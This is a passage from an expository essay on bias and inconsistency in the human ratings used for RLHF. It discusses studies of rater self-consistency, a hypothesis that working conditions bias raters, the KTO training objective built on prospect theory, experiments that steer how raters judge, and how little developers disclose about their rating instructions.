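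Horter and colleagues acknowledge the danger of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret people's choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This reply is good for Linda but weaker for loss aversion, because the experiments show how people choose, and researchers still disagree about whether those choices are irrational. A judge trained on the psychological literature may also have learned to call loss aversion a bias, in which case its verdict would reflect common usage.

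### Checking whether raters agree with themselves

Without an answer key, a developer can still check whether a rater gives the same answer twice. Ghafouri and colleagues, who doubt that annotators always have a preference to report, ran this check on two existing datasets. In PRISM, people score the answers of language models, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rate how harmful prompts are, both on a scale of about 100 points. The researchers used a program that measures similarity of meaning to find pairs of similar items rated by the same person. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points, and found that 19.9 per cent of the pairs in PRISM and 35.7 per cent of those in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

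The most telling cases in PRISM are those in which someone rated exactly the same answer to the same prompt more than once, since items that are only similar can differ in ways that matter. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 such cases in which the ratings differed by 15 points or more. One person gave 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to a model's reply to "Hello", which was a greeting and an offer of help. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

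The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as *non-attitudes*, in which the person had no preference to report, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. Four looked like confusion about the task, and one like a real but unsettled opinion. The ratings alone can't support these distinctions. The researchers counted a 33-point swing as a constructed preference when the answer was about Kanye West, because a person could reasonably find that answer either balanced or evasive. They counted the same swing as a non-attitude when the answer was a greeting, because they saw nothing in a greeting to have a preference about. Their judgment is sensible, but it's another assumption they had to add to the data.

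PluriHarms provides evidence about framing because it includes three pairs of differently worded prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues judged to be equivalent in meaning. In 16.7 per cent of 281 comparisons, a person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to push a nuclear reactor past its safety limits and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. In their own small survey, which they don't present as a controlled experiment, about 13 per cent of participants rated reworded versions of a prompt inconsistently.

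These inconsistencies didn't cancel out. People who were less consistent than the median rated prompts an average of 13.19 points less harmful than the others did. When the researchers removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. A developer training a model to refuse harmful requests would therefore get a noticeably different model depending on whose ratings she kept.

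The paper's abstract presents the 13-point figure as the shift in the average rating that filtering produces, but the results section reports it as the gap between the more consistent and less consistent raters. If both groups supplied the same number of ratings, removing the less consistent group would raise the overall average by only half that gap, or about 6.6 points.

The consistent raters weren't necessarily right either, since someone who rates every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent. Ratings near the top of a scale have less room to differ, so part of the link between consistency and severity may come from the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting the raters would produce a better reward model. They also found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits explained little of the inconsistency, so a developer can't rely on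 those traits to recruit more consistent raters.

A rater can also apply the wrong criterion consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of one person who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both may apply their own interpretation with perfect consistency. Consistency tests also fail to detect stable biases, as does Goldin and Reck's method. The tests are therefore better at detecting that there is no stable preference than at showing that a stable one expresses a value.

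If someone prefers an answer in 75 per cent of contexts, an ordinary reward model gives that answer a lead of 1.10. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this as a representation of weak preference when the person is weighing real considerations that point in different directions. They object when her choices follow the wording of the prompt or the order of the answers, because the model shouldn't learn those effects. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the same lead in both cases, and also when three-quarters of the raters firmly prefer one answer and the rest firmly prefer the other.

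More widely used datasets seldom show the same output to the same person twice, which is partly why Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms. But for some frames, Goldin and Reck's method would work without repeated ratings. Suppose a developer randomises the order of two answers, A and B, and 75 per cent of raters choose A when it appears on the left but only 55 per cent do when it appears on the right. On Goldin and Reck's assumptions, 80 per cent of raters would choose the same answer in either order, and 69 per cent of those prefer A. The other 20 per cent would choose whichever answer is on the left.

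### The conditions in which raters work

A bias shared by many raters is harder to detect by comparing them with one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful work could create one, since raters who spend their days reading distressing material might come to favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. They propose auditing raters' exposure to such material, their hours and other working conditions alongside the comparisons.

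Their paper contains a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no data. Such a bias could survive in a large dataset. Suppose 20 per cent of the labels come from strained raters, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer the comforting answer. If the two answers would otherwise be equally popular, the share of labels favouring the comforting answer rises from 50 to 53 per cent, and the reward gap from 0 to about 0.12. With τ = 0.1, training would then increase the share of comforting answers the model gives from 50 to about 77 per cent.

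Hiring more raters under the same conditions wouldn't remove the shift and might not make the estimate much more precise. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between members of the same group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. They chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

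The hypothesis is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Public reports of psychological strain come mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, with little direct evidence about people who compare answers. The planned pilot would measure the emotional style of three versions of one language model, Tulu 3 8B, on 200 prompts. It would test whether the measurements are reliable, but it couldn't show that raters' stress had caused any difference between the versions.

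Even if stress clearly changes ratings, the stressed ratings may not be mistaken. A rater's state, like the season in Goldin and Reck's example of hot chocolate and ice cream, may change what is good for her as well as what she picks. A distressed rater may understand better than a calm one what would help a user in distress, but her distress is irrelevant if the user wants a tax form explained. An auditor therefore has to know whom the answer is for before treating the shift as a bias.

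### Prospect theory inside the training objective

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) builds a model of biased perception into training instead of trying to remove biases from the labels. The method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only a record of whether each answer was desirable, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, rather than comparisons between answers.

For each answer, KTO calculates r, the logarithm of how many times more likely the model has become to give that answer since training began. It compares r with a reference point z, which measures how far the model has drifted on average. The answer then gets the value

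v = λ_D · σ(β(r − z)) if it is desirable

v = λ_U · σ(β(z − r)) if it is undesirable

The model is trained to raise v by making desirable answers more likely and undesirable ones less likely. The powers in Tversky and Kahneman's equation caused numerical problems, so the S-shaped function σ replaces them. Here β controls how quickly the curve flattens. With the usual β of 0.1, a desirable answer with r 10 above the reference point has a value of 0.73, and so does an undesirable one with r 10 below it.

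The two values are equal because KTO sets both λ_D and λ_U to 1 by default. A larger λ_U would represent loss aversion. After adjusting for the number of examples of each kind, Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving desirable answers between 1 and 1.5 times as much weight as undesirable ones, which is the opposite of loss aversion. When they halved λ_D, so that undesirable answers counted twice as much, the model did worse on three of four benchmarks. They do suggest extra weight on undesirable answers for tasks such as preventing toxic output. Researchers choose these weights to make training work well, not by measuring how much raters mind a bad answer.

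KTO matched or beat direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains a model directly on pairs of answers, for models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one comparison on a test of school mathematics, KTO scored 53.5 per cent, against 40.0 for DPO. But a better mathematics score isn't evidence that the value function describes what people want. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that the function was derived from gambles for money and that people almost certainly judge text differently. They also leave out probability weighting, because a person reading one answer doesn't see the probabilities of all the others.

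KTO maximises the utility that its model of human perception assigns to each answer. If that model included loss aversion, KTO would treat loss aversion as something to satisfy, as account C does. The paper doesn't argue that loss aversion should be treated this way, and its results don't depend on such an argument.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that comparisons can't identify the values in a prospect-theory model of this kind. Suppose two answers to a prompt have rewards of 1 and 0, and the rater's reference point is 0.5. The first answer is a gain for her and the second is a loss. If both rewards were 10 higher and the reference point stayed the same, both answers would be gains. The difference between the rewards would still be 1, so with β = 1 the Bradley-Terry model would still predict that she prefers the first answer 73 per cent of the time. Her comparisons therefore can't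 show whether the second answer was a loss for her or a smaller gain.

KTO does not protect against a bias that most raters share. When raters disagree about two answers and the weights are equal, KTO raises the likelihood of the majority's choice relative to the minority's. Ethayarajh and colleagues present this as an advantage over DPO, which can favour the minority's answer if the starting model favours it strongly enough (by more than 59,000 to 1, with a 75 per cent majority and a β of 0.1). Following the majority helps when the minority's labels are noise, but in the coin toss example it makes the biased answer more likely.

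### Teaching raters to fit the model

Developers can also keep the same model of choice and change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a delivery game. A vehicle loses one point for each move and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. The researchers taught people these rewards, then asked them to compare short stretches of driving.

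People could compare two partial journeys in at least two ways. Suppose one vehicle spends three moves collecting a coin and ends up no closer to its destination, while the other drives three steps directly towards it. The first has scored −2 and the second −3, so the first has the higher *partial return*, the total reward so far. But the first vehicle now needs three more moves than the second to reach its destination, so it will finish 2 points behind. The second therefore has the lower *regret*, which measures how far each decision fell short of the best one. A learner that assumes partial return will misread people who judge by regret, even if those people make no mistakes.

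Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to move people towards judging paths by partial return or by regret. They displayed the relevant number beside each path, trained people to calculate it, or changed only the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage partial return, they instead asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and to encourage regret, they asked which reflected better decision-making.

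| Intervention | People in each condition | Moved towards partial return | Moved towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| display the number | 39 to 43 | yes | yes |
| train people to calculate it | 10 | yes | yes |
| train them in one game, then test them in another | 10 | yes | no |
| change the question | 9 | yes, slightly | no significant effect |

In most conditions, the learner also inferred a better reward function from the comparisons. The exception was training people to use partial return in the original game, where the learned reward functions did comparatively poorly even though people had followed the instructions.

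The last row is close to a framing experiment on raters. Changing a few words shifted people's comparisons, although the rewards they had learned were the same. The experiment had only nine people in each condition, so it provides little evidence about the size of such effects. Their direction can also be hard to predict. In a version of the game with an element of chance, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked which path people would prefer "to start with". They meant to direct attention to where each path was likely to lead, but the only significant shift was towards regret.

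Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their approach changes how people express their rewards without changing the rewards. They could check this because they had assigned the rewards. With real users, a developer couldn't tell whether the training had helped people express what they wanted or changed what they wanted. The experiments didn't address risk aversion or irrationality, though the researchers think similar interventions might.

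For the coin toss, the developer could easily design such an intervention by displaying the average winnings beside each answer and asking, "Which advice would earn the user more money?" Most raters would probably choose "accept". Their comparisons would fit a model without loss aversion, and a learner could recover the reward function they were using. But the question would have given them that reward function. A rater who thinks the user should avoid the loss because it would hurt could not express that view.

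Raters may change their answers even without instructions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work by Treiman and colleagues in which people adjusted their choices when they believed they were training an AI, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm. A rater who would refuse the toss herself might still prefer the answer that recommends it, because she thinks a machine's advice shouldn't reflect her nerves. Another who would accept the toss might prefer the answer that advises against it, because she is more cautious on a stranger's behalf. A developer would be wrong to treat either comparison as a record of what the rater wants for herself.

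Commercial developers already give raters instructions. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF is partly a survey and partly content moderation, because companies tell raters in advance how to interpret good behaviour and then filter out or merge their disagreements. They base this on a critical reading of OpenAI's technical reports and product documents since 2017, and conclude that companies disclose too little about the process for outsiders to evaluate it properly. If a company's reward model gives "decline" the higher score, an outsider who hasn't seen the instructions can't tell whether the raters disliked the risk themselves or were following a rule that financial advice should be cautious.
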